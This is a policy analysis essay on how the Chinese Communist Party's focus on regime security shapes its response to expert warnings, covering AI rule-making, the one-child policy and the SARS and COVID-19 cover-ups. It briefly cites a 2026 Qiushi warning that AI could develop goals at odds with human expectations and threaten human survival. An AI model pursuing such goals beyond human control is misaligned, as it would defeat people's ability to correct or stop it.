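# How China's concern for regime security shapes its attention to catastrophic AI risk

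## What regime security means and how expert advice reaches China's leaders

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 and allows no rival for power. It also wants the country to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030, a goal that the State Council, China's cabinet, set in a 2017 national plan. Some of China's most prominent computer scientists think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe (mass death or lasting harm on a national or global scale). They have in mind misuse, accidents and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, dates the first such concerns among the country's scientific elite to about 2020. When scientists warn of such a catastrophe, what makes China's leaders act or not act?

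Analysts of Chinese politics use the term "regime security" for the survival of Communist Party rule and of the institutions and ideology that support it. Party documents call nearly the same thing "political security", and official doctrine treats it as the foundation of every other kind of security. An expert who warns of a threat to political security can expect the leaders' attention, but it is much less obvious whether they would see a warning about AI that way.

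### Political security in Party doctrine

Xi Jinping became Party leader in late 2012. A year later the Party announced a new Central National Security Commission under him, and at its first meeting, on April 15, 2014, he presented the doctrine of comprehensive national security (also translated as "holistic" or "overall"). Under the doctrine, officials treat many issues as security matters, including pandemics, climate change, culture and mass migration as well as foreign armies and threats to China's territory. The commission belongs to the Party rather than the government and has branches down to the county level.

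A 2015 Chinese law defines national security to include state power, territorial integrity, the people's well-being and sustainable development, without ranking them. In *The Edge of an Abyss*, the American China specialist Jude Blanchette (2022) argues that the list hides a ranking, with political security at the core, and that "CCP security" would be a more accurate name for it. An article on a website of the Party's personnel department compares political security to the heart, without which even the strongest body dies. In *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2023) likewise calls political security "essentially regime security" and says it covers the socialist system, the Party's leadership and the authority of the Central Committee with Xi at its core.

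Chinese officials are open about this. In the May 2025 white paper *China's National Security in the New Era*, the government describes national security as "grounded in political security" and writes that Party leadership and the socialist system must remain intact. Blanchette concludes from such language that, in practice, the doctrine ranks the Party above the well-being of the Chinese people. The government would presumably deny that the two need ranking, since the same sentence of the white paper makes the people's safety the purpose of national security and political security its foundation. The dispute has little practical importance for most dangers, but it matters for one that could kill a great many people without at first threatening the Party.

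In principle, the doctrine suits warnings about things that have not happened yet. Greitens calls it highly preventive, with a constant stress on monitoring and early warning. In May 2023 the commission approved a document on both, and at the same meeting the leaders called for better governance of data and AI. But Blanchette fears that officials who learn to look for threats everywhere will have little time or room to work out which ones matter most. The threats Xi dwells on are also often ideological. He has argued that regimes often begin to disintegrate in the realm of ideas, which may help explain why a news app can alarm Party officials sooner than a laboratory does.

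### Growth is a security matter too

The official phrase for the trade-off is "coordinating development and security". It calls for both growth and risk control but sets no fixed rule for which takes priority. A manual distributed to Party committees across China in 2022 compares development and security to a pair of wings or the two wheels of a cart.

Scholars disagree about how China's leaders weigh security against development. Blanchette thinks that security now takes precedence. Greitens finds that leaders describe the two as equally important, with security as the "prerequisite" for development. The manual still calls economic development the Party's "essential and foundational work". Local officials have to interpret these priorities with growth figures to measure development but hardly any measure of success in security. Greitens expects agencies to weigh the two differently, according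 to their own missions.

The Party has a historical reason to see economic growth as protection for its rule. The introduction to *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the Center for Strategic Translation's 2023 translation from the manual, argues that a single-minded pursuit of growth saved Communist rule in China while stagnant economies brought down communist governments elsewhere. The Party now hopes technology will drive much of that growth. Technology also offers protection against foreign governments that might cut off supplies. The Chinese text of the 2025 white paper lists dependence on others for some key technologies, and an economic recovery that is not yet solid, among the country's security risks, but the official English translation omits both. Sheehan reported in 2024 that Chinese policy advisers often quote an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest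 threat to security." A scientist who asks the leaders to slow AI down therefore faces a security argument as well as a commercial one.

AI can also damage the political value of growth. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that in the past two years, fear of losing work to AI has spread from ordinary people to policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, to high-level officials. The Party has also begun to worry about the public's fear. Its leaders can understand the danger of mass unemployment without help from computer scientists.

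The balance between control and growth in China's AI policy has shifted since 2017. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle that follows the leaders' view of China's technological position and economy. If this is right, whether a warning about AI risk persuades them could depend on its timing as well as its merits.

Official talk of danger also needs careful handling because it may not show why a policy was adopted. The manual gives security grounds for almost every policy. It supports environmental protection, for example, because pollution easily provokes discontent. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors cannot tell whether these are real motives or later justifications. They suggest that talk of danger may simply be the easiest way to persuade a reluctant bureaucracy or a security-minded general secretary. People who want the state to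 take AI risk seriously have the same incentive to use such language.

Such talk is even harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The white paper's sentence about the people's safety and political security uses it for both. Companies that register a recommendation algorithm with the state must complete an *anquan* self-assessment, which is meant mainly to keep politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful content from spreading. Researchers who test whether a model has dangerous capabilities also call their subject *anquan*. For years leaders said that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan concludes from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. The word alone is therefore weak evidence of what a speaker means, but the surrounding text can help. In a major Party decision of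 July 2024, a clause about AI *anquan* appeared next to disaster relief and biosafety, so it probably concerned something other than censorship.

### From an expert's worry to a written instruction

Sheehan thinks senior academics have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than their American counterparts. They fill the government's advisory bodies, while technology executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate. But according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message when told to, though they have considerable leeway where the top leaders have not yet made up their minds.

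A professor who believes a new technology is dangerous can publish an article, which may eventually reach officials, but confidential channels are more direct. Xinhua, the state news agency, produces internal reference reports, restricted bulletins that carry news and advice to officials and are never made public. Universities and think tanks write similar reports. Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, known as academicians, can send recommendations up through their academies. At each stage, editors and office staff choose what goes further, so the professor must first persuade people whose job is to guess what leaders need or want to read.

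A leader who receives the report may circle their own name to show that they have seen it, or write an instruction, sometimes only a few words long, telling a ministry to investigate or prepare a policy. The instruction is not a law and does not bind companies, but the officials who receive it have to respond because of the leader's rank. The ministry then calls in experts, often from the same universities and think tanks, and starts drafting. When several ministries have a stake, one of the Party's central commissions can decide who does what. These include commissions for national security, cyberspace and, since 2023, science and technology. The largest decisions go to the Politburo, the body of about two dozen top Party leaders, which also hears from experts directly at its collective study sessions.

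Almost all of this happens out of public view. Reports and instructions tend to become public when state media want to credit a leader with foresight, or years later in memoirs and official histories. The absence of a warning from the public record therefore does not prove that nobody gave one.

The most celebrated case dates from March 1986, when four senior scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader. The United States was working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence plan, and Western Europe had started a joint technology programme called Eureka. The four, veterans of China's weapons and space research, feared that their country would fall permanently behind. They bypassed the ministries and got the letter to Deng through a personal connection. Two days after the date on the letter, Deng wrote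 an instruction calling for a quick decision. A large group of experts worked out the details, and before the end of the year the leadership had approved the 863 programme, named after the year and month of the letter. It funded research in fields from biotechnology to automation. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research who now speaks often about the technology's dangers, was one of the programme's experts on intelligent robots.

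The episode shows how quickly expert advice can reach China's top leader, but it makes the system look more receptive to warnings than it is. The four men warned that China had too little advanced technology, and their remedy, more money for science, promised both growth and national strength. Experts who warn that a technology is too dangerous are asking leaders to hold it back. People also retell this story because the letter worked, while the letters that Deng's staff put aside have been forgotten.

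### How China makes its AI rules

AI rules have mostly taken longer and passed through more hands. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) starts from finished regulations and traces each part back to its origin. It describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the real world, such as a new technology or business model, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine what sort of problem it is. In the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over remedies, and the Party and state bureaucracies then turn some of these into rules. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers. Up to 2023, experts and bureaucrats did most of the work on AI rules. Xi set the direction, but Sheehan found no sign that he managed the details as he had with the "zero COVID" policy.

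China's first binding rules on algorithms went through this funnel. In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms decide what each user saw, because it considered this a threat to its power to set the public agenda. Face-swap videos soon raised concerns about deepfakes as well. According to a study from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), these concerns moved through the bureaucracy from 2017 to 2020, while regulators took stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and technical organisations to explore the options. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on both problems. The rules on recommendation algorithms followed at the end of 2021, more than four years after the Party turned against ByteDance, and the rules on deepfakes in November 2022.

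The text changed a good deal before it was final. Academics and journalists had documented how delivery platforms' algorithms pushed couriers into exploitative and dangerous work, and after a public outcry the authorities added protections for such workers to a regulation that had begun as a way to control news. Companies also had influence. Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis", which replaced "deepfakes" in the rules. The couriers' case matters to anyone warning of catastrophe because, once a political worry has prompted a regulation, experts can add other concerns to it, including some that would be unlikely to produce a regulation by themselves.

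The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, led this process. It brought its favoured issues before the Central Committee, wrote the drafts with help from experts at think tanks under other ministries, and then recruited other ministries as co-signatories. Experts with a more general brief achieved less. A committee attached to the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms in 2021 under which humans should keep control over AI, but these were non-binding guidance. The newest body of this kind, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), dates from February 2025.

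Sheehan derived the model from rules about online content, the CAC's own field, and even then doubted that the agency could keep its lead once regulation turned to other fields, such as frontier research. The model is also hard to apply to catastrophic risk, because the process usually starts with a visible incident or public anger, as it did with ByteDance's feeds and face-swap videos. A catastrophe that has not happened provides neither, so experts have to start the process themselves.

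### Three rival expectations

What should one expect, then, when the danger is catastrophic? Analysts could defend at least three answers, and each has some evidence behind it.

Concern for regime security may make China's leaders receptive to warnings about catastrophic AI risk. A party that wants control over everything important should dislike a machine that nobody controls, and its doctrine favors acting early. If so, warnings from respected scientists should reach the top before any disaster, official texts should discuss loss of control plainly, and binding duties should follow even where they reduce growth somewhat. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Sheehan's view that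 no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. The post also cautions that some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion, and that the article doesn't call for a slowdown.

Or the same concern may leave less room for warnings about catastrophe. On this account, officials have limited attention and give it to what visibly threatens the Party, such as hostile content, unrest or foreign subversion. They answer these warnings with respectful language and voluntary standards, while the binding rules and inspections go to content control. The history of the algorithm rules fits this well. So does Rogier Creemers's view in *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), a pair of commentaries by Arcesati and Creemers. Creemers, of Leiden University, writes that risk management comes first in China's approach to AI, particularly where "threats to regime integrity" are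 at play. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Berlin think tank MERICS, puts more weight on how security and development reinforce each other even as they compete. In September 2026, when the heads of American AI companies were calling for a slowdown, the French review *Le Grand Continent* judged in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that the Party worried above all about its own grip on politics. Warnings can get even less attention when they come from foreigners. Sheehan and Zhuang write in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) that if someone combines a proposal on technology with an attack on the Party, the Party will respond to the attack.

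If the filtering account is right, a warning about catastrophe can still succeed, provided it is presented as a political warning. Officials would probably pay more attention to a runaway AI system if an adviser described it as a force inside China that the Party cannot command than if the adviser described it as a threat to humanity. The receptive account is similar, except that leaders connect catastrophic AI risk to the Party's control themselves, rather than needing someone to make the connection for them.

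The remaining possibility is that talk of AI safety mainly serves China's standing abroad, by winning it a seat in international negotiations and a reputation for responsibility. If so, China's statements should cluster around summits and address foreigners, and it should impose few obligations at home. China accepted no new requirements when it signed the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and its officials had often said they feared being excluded from international rule-making. Sheehan could not tell at the time whether the signature reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering".

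Two findings count against this account. Sheehan's 2023 study found that global leadership in governance was only a "nice-to-have" for the people behind China's AI rules. A government seeking foreign approval would also have been unlikely to start with recommendation algorithms, which played little part in the international debate. Second, most of the scientists' statements that the Logogram essay examines were made in Chinese on Chinese platforms, many of them in speeches to audiences in China, and were not promoted in English. But these findings concern content rules and scientists, and diplomats may well have other motives.

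### Five questions for each case

A speech in which a senior official worries about AI escaping human control is compatible with all three accounts. So is a voluntary safety framework. Better evidence comes from decisions that cost something, and from the order in which things happened. Five questions bring it out, and they apply to the one-child policy or the SARS epidemic as readily as to AI:

1. Who gave the warning, and through what channel?
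2. Did the leaders see the danger as a threat to Party rule, to growth or to neither?
3. What did they do? A speech, a technical standard and a binding rule are different things, even when all of them contain the word *anquan*.
4. How long did it take, counting from the first warning that the record shows?
5. Did officials carry the decision out? Inspections, penalties and delayed products are evidence here, and the text of a regulation is not.

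The question about Party rule and growth is the hardest to answer because leaders seldom explain their motives. The answer has to rest on what they said or wrote before they acted. If we assumed that leaders acted because they felt threatened, we would find regime security behind every decision. Where the records remain secret, the answer can only be tentative.

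## The one-child policy: when scientists' forecast of disaster became policy

From 1980 to 2015 the Chinese government limited most city couples to one child, and for much of that time it let many farming couples have a second only if the first was a girl. Shortly before the policy began, a small group of scientists forecast that China could have more than four billion people by 2080. Like the scientists who wrote the 863 letter in 1986, the most prominent of them came from weapons research. But the birth limits this group proposed affected almost every family in the country.

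An earlier warning about population came in July 1957, when Ma Yinchu, the president of Peking University, called for birth control in the *People's Daily*. According to *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026), Mao Zedong disagreed, a national campaign attacked Ma's theory, and Ma had to resign in 1960. In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) doubt that this ended discussion of the subject, because Mao had said much the same as Ma in 1957 and the state resumed its birth control work in the early 1960s.

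The state began to enforce limits on births in the 1970s, while Mao was still in power. Its "later, longer, fewer" campaign demanded later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, and local officials pressed women with unapproved pregnancies to have abortions. The total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates lasted all her life. Gu and Cai (2011) put China's at 5.81 in 1970 and 2.72 in 1978, so most of the fall in Chinese fertility came before the state announced the one-child policy. But officials worried that the very large generation born in the 1960s would soon be having children.

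### The forecast

Song Jian had studied cybernetics, the science of controlling machines and other systems, in Moscow, and worked on missiles. His patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. According to a newspaper feature that Wenxuecity (2024) republished in Chinese, Song met the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder in the Netherlands in 1975 and again in Finland in 1978. Olsder told him about applying mathematical models to birth rates, work inspired by warnings that the world's resources were limited. Back in China, Song gave a stack of European papers to his colleague Li Guangyuan, who collected figures from the statistics bureau and the police ministry and began running projections on a computer.

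The method treats a population as something to steer, like a missile. People grow a year older every year, death rates remove some of them, and births add new ones:

births in a year = F × the sum, over all ages, of (number of women of that age × share of lifetime births that falls at that age)

F is the total fertility rate, the only variable the state is supposed to adjust. *人口发展的双线性最优控制* ("Bilinear Optimal Control of Population Development"), an article in China's automation journal, sets out the general problem of finding the path of fertility that best leads to a desired population. "Bilinear" means the control multiplies the thing being controlled, as F multiplies the number of women.

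For their public forecasts the team simply held F constant for a century. In February 1980 the national newspaper *Guangming Daily* published the results, which The Christian Science Monitor, in *China*, passed on to foreign readers:

| Children per woman | Population in 2000 | Peak | Population in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.414 billion | none by 2080 | 4.26 billion |
| 2 | – | 1.539 billion in 2052 | – |
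| 1.5 | 1.125 billion | 1.172 billion in 2027 | – |
| 1 | – | 1.054 billion in 2004 | 370 million |

The frightening number in the top row, 4.26 billion people, assumes that Chinese women would have three children each for a hundred years. Fertility had already fallen below that level, from 3.24 in 1976 to 2.75 in 1979, according to figures in China Daily (2010).

The team's arithmetic was sound. After visiting China in January 1982, the American demographer Nathan Keyfitz made his own projection in *Population and Employment in China* (Keyfitz, 1982). He found that even if births fell at once to the level at which each generation just replaces itself, the population would pass 1.5 billion by 2075, because so many young people had yet to become parents. This was close to the team's two-child result. The projections did not settle how small a population China needed, or how soon.

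Song's team claimed that China's optimal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that the country could reach it only if fertility came closer to one child per woman than to two. Whyte, Wang and Cai call the team's claims pseudo-scientific and trace them to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that predicted disaster if population and industry kept expanding. Song's team could use control theory to calculate how to reach a population target, but not to justify choosing 700 million.

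The team's own table also weakens the case for the policy it helped to justify. In September 1980 the leadership set the goal of keeping the population within 1.2 billion at the end of the century. At 1.5 children per woman, the forecast never exceeds 1.172 billion, so China could have met the goal while letting half of its couples have two children. The Monitor reported that Chinese experts rejected this option because it would not slow growth enough in the next two decades, when the country needed to raise living standards quickly.

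### How it reached the leaders

Song began sending reports to officials in late 1979. That December, Li Guangyuan presented the work at a national conference on population in Chengdu. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial Party school who became the policy's best-known Chinese critic, was in the room. Liang (2009), in *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景* ("The Background to the Making of the One-Child Policy"), recalls that Li "conquered" the audience. Li told them that his computer could print a hundred-year forecast in under an hour. The deputy head of the State Council's birth-planning group listened from the platform, visibly delighted. A year earlier, the organisers of a similar conference had admitted Li only as an observer because they saw no place for an engineer among population scholars.

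In early February 1980 Qian Xuesen and the economist Xu Dixin each wrote to Chen Muhua, the vice-premier in charge of birth planning. Beijing's newspapers carried the forecasts on February 14, and in March the *People's Daily* printed a long article by Song, Li and two co-authors. One co-author, the economist Tian Xueyuan, took part in meetings that the Party's Secretariat ordered that year and drafted the report to the Secretariat. On September 25, less than a year after Song's first reports, the Central Committee published an open letter asking Party and Youth League members to have only one child.

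The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has given the most influential explanation of this success. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh, 2005), she argues that Song used the resources of defence science and the self-confidence of an elite scientist to redefine the population problem, devise a radical solution and persuade the leaders that it was "the only way out". Social scientists had few means of countering this. Liu Zheng, a leading demographer at People's University, told the Monitor that population theory had been a "forbidden zone" after the attack on Ma. Defence scientists had prestige, computers and powerful friends, and could sum up their message in one alarming number. The publisher's summary of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008) even says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking.

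### Had the leaders already decided?

The dates don't fit that account well. Liang starts with February 1978, when the premier, Hua Guofeng, promised to bring population growth below 1 percent a year within three years. In June a leading group under Chen Muhua met to find a way to do it, and by October the Central Committee had endorsed the formula "one is best, two at most". In January 1979 a national meeting of birth-planning officials called for economic restrictions on couples who had a second child. That year officials were already counting couples with one-child certificates on their statistical forms. On December 18, 1979, Chen announced that "two at most" had been dropped from the formula. Liang thinks the letters of February 1980 show that she had not noticed Song's research until then. By that time, he writes, the policy was already under way and could not be reversed.

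Whyte, Wang and Cai also find that leaders were considering a one-child rule in 1978 because they were looking for any way to raise economic growth per person. They read Song's projections as a "scientific-sounding justification" for what leaders already wanted. White, in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, traces the state's claim to regulate childbearing to the 1950s and the enforcement of birth limits to the early 1970s. This history makes the one-child rule look less like a sudden change brought about by engineers.

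Neither side has the documents that would settle the matter. Liang could not find the original records of the June 1978 meeting. He also points out that the leading group and the Central Committee took an unusually long time, about four months, to produce and approve its report. The delay may mean that leaders were hesitant, in which case they could still have been swayed. Liang also has a stake in the argument because he championed the rival plan. Greenhalgh drew on years of conversations with Chinese insiders, which other scholars cannot easily check. The official newspaper China Daily, in its 2011 profile *Song Jian*, credits Song with helping to formulate the policy, but a government might well prefer a scientific origin for a measure that caused so much suffering.

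Chen and her colleagues probably chose the direction before they had heard of Song. The forecasts then helped them harden the policy and dismiss the two-child option. Even Liu Zheng followed them. In March 1979 his group had proposed banning third children and encouraging couples to stop at one, without opposing a second. By early 1980 he was working from the leaders' target of zero growth by 2000, and he told the Monitor that China could not reach it unless couples had no more than one child by 1985.

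In the speeches that Liang quotes, the leaders described a danger to growth. They talked about growth rates and the size of the population, not the Party's survival. Keyfitz heard similar reasons in 1982, namely too little food and too few jobs for the generation born in the 1960s. He thought the shortage of jobs for school-leavers could become a crisis, so there was a political risk, but an indirect one.

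### The alternative in Yicheng

Officials carried out the decision forcefully. In 1983 alone, Chinese clinics performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. Yet fertility rose in the first years of the policy and fluctuated for most of the decade. The central leaders had expected trouble in the countryside. In September 1981 the Secretariat considered letting all rural couples have two children. It dropped the idea after it consulted the provincial Party secretaries that December and none of them spoke in favour of relaxing the policy. In 1984 it allowed some rural couples a second child, mainly those whose first was a girl.

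Liang argued for a simpler policy, under which every couple could have two children and China would still meet the 1.2 billion goal, provided that couples married later and waited longer between births. The central government let him try this in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province, from 1985. Women could marry at 23 and men at 25, and a woman could have her first child at 24 and her second at 30 (China Daily, 2011). Yang Chunxiang, the family-planning chief in the village of Ren Wang, put the fine for a second child at about a fifth of an average couple's yearly income for each year that it came early, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese county reins in birth-rate*.

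The population explosion that local officials had feared did not happen. China Daily (2013) reported that the county's population grew by 22.8 percent between 1982 and 2010, against 29.8 percent for the country and 41.2 percent for Shanxi. Migration could explain part of that difference. *Too early or too late*, by Qin and Wang, provides a better test by comparing Yicheng with a "synthetic" Yicheng, a weighted mix of places without the two-child rule whose birth rates had followed Yicheng's before 1985. According to N-IUSSP's summary of the study, *30 years of experience of the two-child policy in Yicheng, China*, the rule made hardly any difference to births in the short run and added about two a year per 1,000 people in the long run. That increase was far too small to bring back the birth rates of the 1960s.

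The Yicheng trial began in 1985, too late to affect the debate of 1980, but it shows how little a successful experiment mattered once the policy was in place. Other places ran similar trials. In *建议尽快实行“普遍允许二孩与提倡适当晚育”政策* (2012), a proposal to allow two children everywhere, the demographer Zeng Yi cited more than twenty years of experience in areas with 8.4 million people.

### Why repeal took so long

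The 1980 open letter suggested that the policy could change after thirty years. Tian, who had helped make the case for the policy, later asked the government to keep that promise.

By then births had been low for a long time. Surveys by the National Family Planning Commission found fertility of 1.65 births per woman in 1991 and 1.52 in 1992, well below the 2.1 or so at which a population replaces itself. Most scholars did not believe the figures, because the policy gave both parents and local officials a reason to leave births out of the record. Parents hid children born outside the quota, and from 1991 officials could lose a promotion if they missed their birth targets. This made it hard to trust evidence that might have ended the policy, and the government used an estimate of about 1.8 for years.

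In 2004 the demographer Guo Zhigang concluded from the 2000 census that fertility really had fallen below 1.5 children per woman. Most of his colleagues disagreed. The next year Zeng (2005), in *论二孩晚育政策软着陆的必要性与可行性* ("The Need for and Feasibility of a Soft Landing through Late Second Births"), called for a gradual move to allowing two children. He warned of rapid ageing, a shrinking workforce, a pension shortfall and too few girls. But in 2007 a government research group led by prominent academicians reported that fertility was 1.8, about the right level, but might rebound, and advised the state to keep strict limits.

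The 2010 census confirmed very low fertility, and many more social scientists joined Guo Zhigang's side. But in 2011 a team under the demographer Zhai Zhenwu estimated that if all couples could have two children from 2012, annual births would peak at 49.95 million and fertility at about 4.5 children per woman. Other scholars' estimates were far lower. Guo and colleagues report that Zhai's figures persuaded the government to move cautiously, and in November 2013 it extended the right to a second child only to couples in which one partner was an only child. This change covered about 12 percent as many couples as a general two-child rule would have. The expected surge in births did not appear. In October 2015 the leadership announced that all couples could have two children from 2016. Annual births rose from 16.5 million to about 18 million for two years. By 2025 they were below 8 million, and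 the government was paying parents to have children.

China's leaders had experts on their side both in 1980 and after 2000, when the profession was divided, but they required less proof in 1980. The state acted on a hundred-year forecast by Song's team without waiting for a census or a county trial. Guo Zhigang had a census from the start, but the government accepted his conclusion only after another census and a partial relaxation of the policy. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that China lost more than ten years as a result.

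The demographers, like Song, warned of a threat to growth, but that was not enough to win them a quick hearing. Song had given the leaders a stronger reason to do what they were already doing. The demographers were asking them to admit that a policy was failing while a large bureaucracy, with offices down to the village level, still depended on it. The government merged the birth-planning commission into the health ministry in March 2013 and first relaxed the policy eight months later.

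## SARS and COVID-19: suppressed warnings, then mass mobilisation

China's leaders had decades to reconsider population forecasts, but they have only weeks to respond to a new infectious disease. Twice this century, doctors in China noticed such a disease early while officials kept most of what they knew from the public. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in late 2002 and killed 349 people in mainland China. COVID-19, caused by a related coronavirus, appeared in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, in late 2019. In both epidemics the government said almost nothing at first, then imposed quarantine on an enormous scale. After SARS, it built a computer network to stop local officials from hiding future outbreaks.

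### SARS, 2002–2003

The earliest known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, Guangdong, in mid-November 2002. Yanzhong Huang, a global health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes what followed in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Local health workers knew of a "strange disease" by mid-December, and a team of national and provincial experts finished a report on it by January 27. Officials classified the report as top secret, and for three days nobody authorised to open it was available. By the time the provincial health bureau sent hospitals a bulletin, most of their staff were on holiday for the Chinese New Year. State secrecy rules made any outbreak secret until the health ministry announced it, so doctors and journalists who spoke earlier risked punishment.

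On February 8, people in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, began texting each other about a "deadly flu". Three days later provincial officials admitted to 305 cases, and the city government announced that it had the disease under control. On February 23 the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the press from reporting on the disease. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, was about to meet and install a new government, and officials wanted no bad news. In early March doctors at Beijing's military hospitals were briefed on the dangers of SARS and ordered not to publicise them. Beijing's city authorities hid the size of the outbreak even from the Party's central leaders.

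Ignorance played a part too. The top-secret report did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious, and in February the chief virologist of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) blamed it on chlamydia, a bacterium.

On April 3 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in the city, emailed two television stations, accusing the minister of lying. Neither used the email, but *Time* magazine put the story on its website on April 9. Jiang knew of at least 120 cases at three military hospitals, according to a Hoover Institution analysis. Also on April 9, Ma Xiaowei, a vice-minister of health, said Beijing had 22 cases in total and assured reporters that the numbers were correct. Ma was running the national health authority when COVID-19 broke out.

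On April 17 the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, warned officials not to cover up cases and demanded accurate reports. Three days later the leadership dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong. On April 28 the epidemiologist Zeng Guang gave the top leaders a 40-minute lecture. Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) recounts that he saw President Hu Jintao nod at the advice to publish the figures. By then state media were publishing them daily, so the lecture supported a decision the leaders had already made.

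Local officials now hurried to show their zeal by sealing off villages and campuses. By May 7 they had quarantined 18,000 people in Beijing alone. By the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials for a slack response. The last two patients left hospital on August 16.

Premier Wen Jiabao told the cabinet that the people's health, reform, development, stability and China's international image were all at stake. Huang calls the epidemic the worst socio-political crisis for the leadership since the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Officials had initially kept quiet to protect growth and stability. Jiang's disclosure probably changed their calculation, because secrecy could no longer protect either once it had been exposed.

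### The reporting system

China spent 700 million yuan on a network through which hospitals could report infectious diseases straight to China CDC within hours. Yang and Li write in *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* (2024) that the network connected every local disease control centre and 98 percent of medical institutions above county level. In 2004 China added a channel for pneumonia of unknown cause, which SARS had been at first.

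This channel was working badly long before there was an outbreak in Wuhan to conceal. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff from the Chinese and American disease control agencies checked admissions at two hospitals in Anhui province for three months in 2016. They found 335 patients who met the official definition, which required fever, pneumonia on an X-ray, a normal or low white blood cell count and no improvement after several days of antibiotics. The hospitals had reported none of them to the national system. In 76 percent of the interviews about these cases, the doctor responsible did not know that the system existed, and national training had stopped in 2008.

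The definition was also too broad to be practical. Xiang and colleagues estimated that full reporting would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year, far more than laboratories could investigate. During a bird flu outbreak in 2013, the authorities let doctors report cases without first getting an expert committee's approval. They received 1,118 reports in five weeks, more than in the previous ten years, and soon brought the committees back. Screening reports had a sound practical purpose, but it also gave officials a chance to block the ones they did not want.

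### What officials knew in Wuhan

Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reconstructs the first weeks of COVID-19 in *Wuhan* (2024). Oxford University Press's *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), which draws on the book, states that several Wuhan hospitals had reported unexplained pneumonia to local disease control centres by December 27, 2019. A company in Guangzhou had already found a new coronavirus in one patient's sample. But the hospitals did not use the national network for these first reports. The head of China CDC, George Gao Fu, learned of the outbreak from social media on the evening of December 30.

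That day investigators defined a case as a pneumonia patient who had been to the Huanan Seafood Market, or a relative of one. A hospital doctor, Zhang Jixian, had just reported seven patients, and the first three were a family with no known connection to the market. The definition excluded patients like them, who were the best evidence that the virus passed between humans. Dali Yang said in an interview with Peaple (2024) that some leading experts feared a wider definition would mean too many tests in the flu season. The narrow definition was a scientific mistake rather than a cover-up, but it suited officials who hoped the outbreak was small.

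Officials did hide other things. The table compares what these officials or hospital doctors knew with what the public heard. It uses Oxford University Press's chronology and Huang's May 2020 essay, *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*.

| Date | Known to officials or doctors | Told to the public |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 | A laboratory has found a new coronavirus | 27 cases of viral pneumonia |
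| January 5 | A Shanghai laboratory has the whole genome and warns the National Health Commission | 59 cases, with "no clear evidence" of spread between people |
| January 6 | China CDC raises its emergency response to the second-highest level | Nothing about the change |
| January 11 | Staff in several Wuhan hospitals have caught the virus | No infected health workers and no new patients since January 3 |
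| January 15 | China CDC moves to its highest emergency level | The risk of sustained spread between people is low |

Wuhan's police announced on January 1 that they had punished eight "rumormongers", and national television broadcast the news the next day. The police also made Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates, sign a statement admitting he had made false claims. From January 6 to 17 the city and then the province held their annual political meetings, and for most of that time the city reported no new cases. *The Lessons and Experiences That Can Be Learned From China*, a peer-reviewed article, counts 16 briefings by the city's health commission up to January 20 and finds that the briefings failed to convey that the disease was infectious.

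The reporting network was supposed to bypass local officials, but it failed to do so. On January 9 Zhongnan Hospital entered two cases and received confirmation, but the cases disappeared from the system. Huang cites a report in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that provincial health officials had deleted them. On January 12 the province ruled that hospitals could report a case only after city and provincial experts had confirmed it and the provincial health commission had approved. According to Huang, the network was down from January 10 until January 24.

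### How far the centre was to blame

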